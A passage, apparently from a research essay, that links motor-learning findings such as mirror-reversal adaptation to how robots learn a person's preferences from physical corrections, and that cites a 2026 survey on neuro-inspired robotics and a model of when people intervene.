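Here $r$ is the reward, $y$ is where the hand lands, $a$ is the action and $\phi$ is the learner's adjustable settings. The algorithm got worse after the mirror reversal, as people do. In this task $dr/dy$ is known, since landing closer to the target is better, and the algorithm has to learn $dy/da$, how its actions move the hand. A robot learning from corrections usually has a fairly accurate model of how its commands move the arm, but has to learn which outcomes are better.

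A recent survey, *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (Zhang and Deng, 2026), also leaves this gap open. It proposes borrowing from the nervous system for robot touch, vision, movement and planning. For example, a predictor modelled on the cerebellum would forecast the result of each command and recalibrate itself from its own errors. None of its chapters is about using a person's corrections to learn what they want.

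Wang and Fitzgerald instead use psychology to model the person giving the correction. They assume that behaviour looks steadily worse until someone steps in, based on research suggesting that people monitor actions continuously and intervene once deviations have built up. Motor learning research could also help model this person. Someone pushing an unfamiliar robot arm is also learning how it responds to force, so their first few pushes may be weaker evidence of what they want than their later ones.
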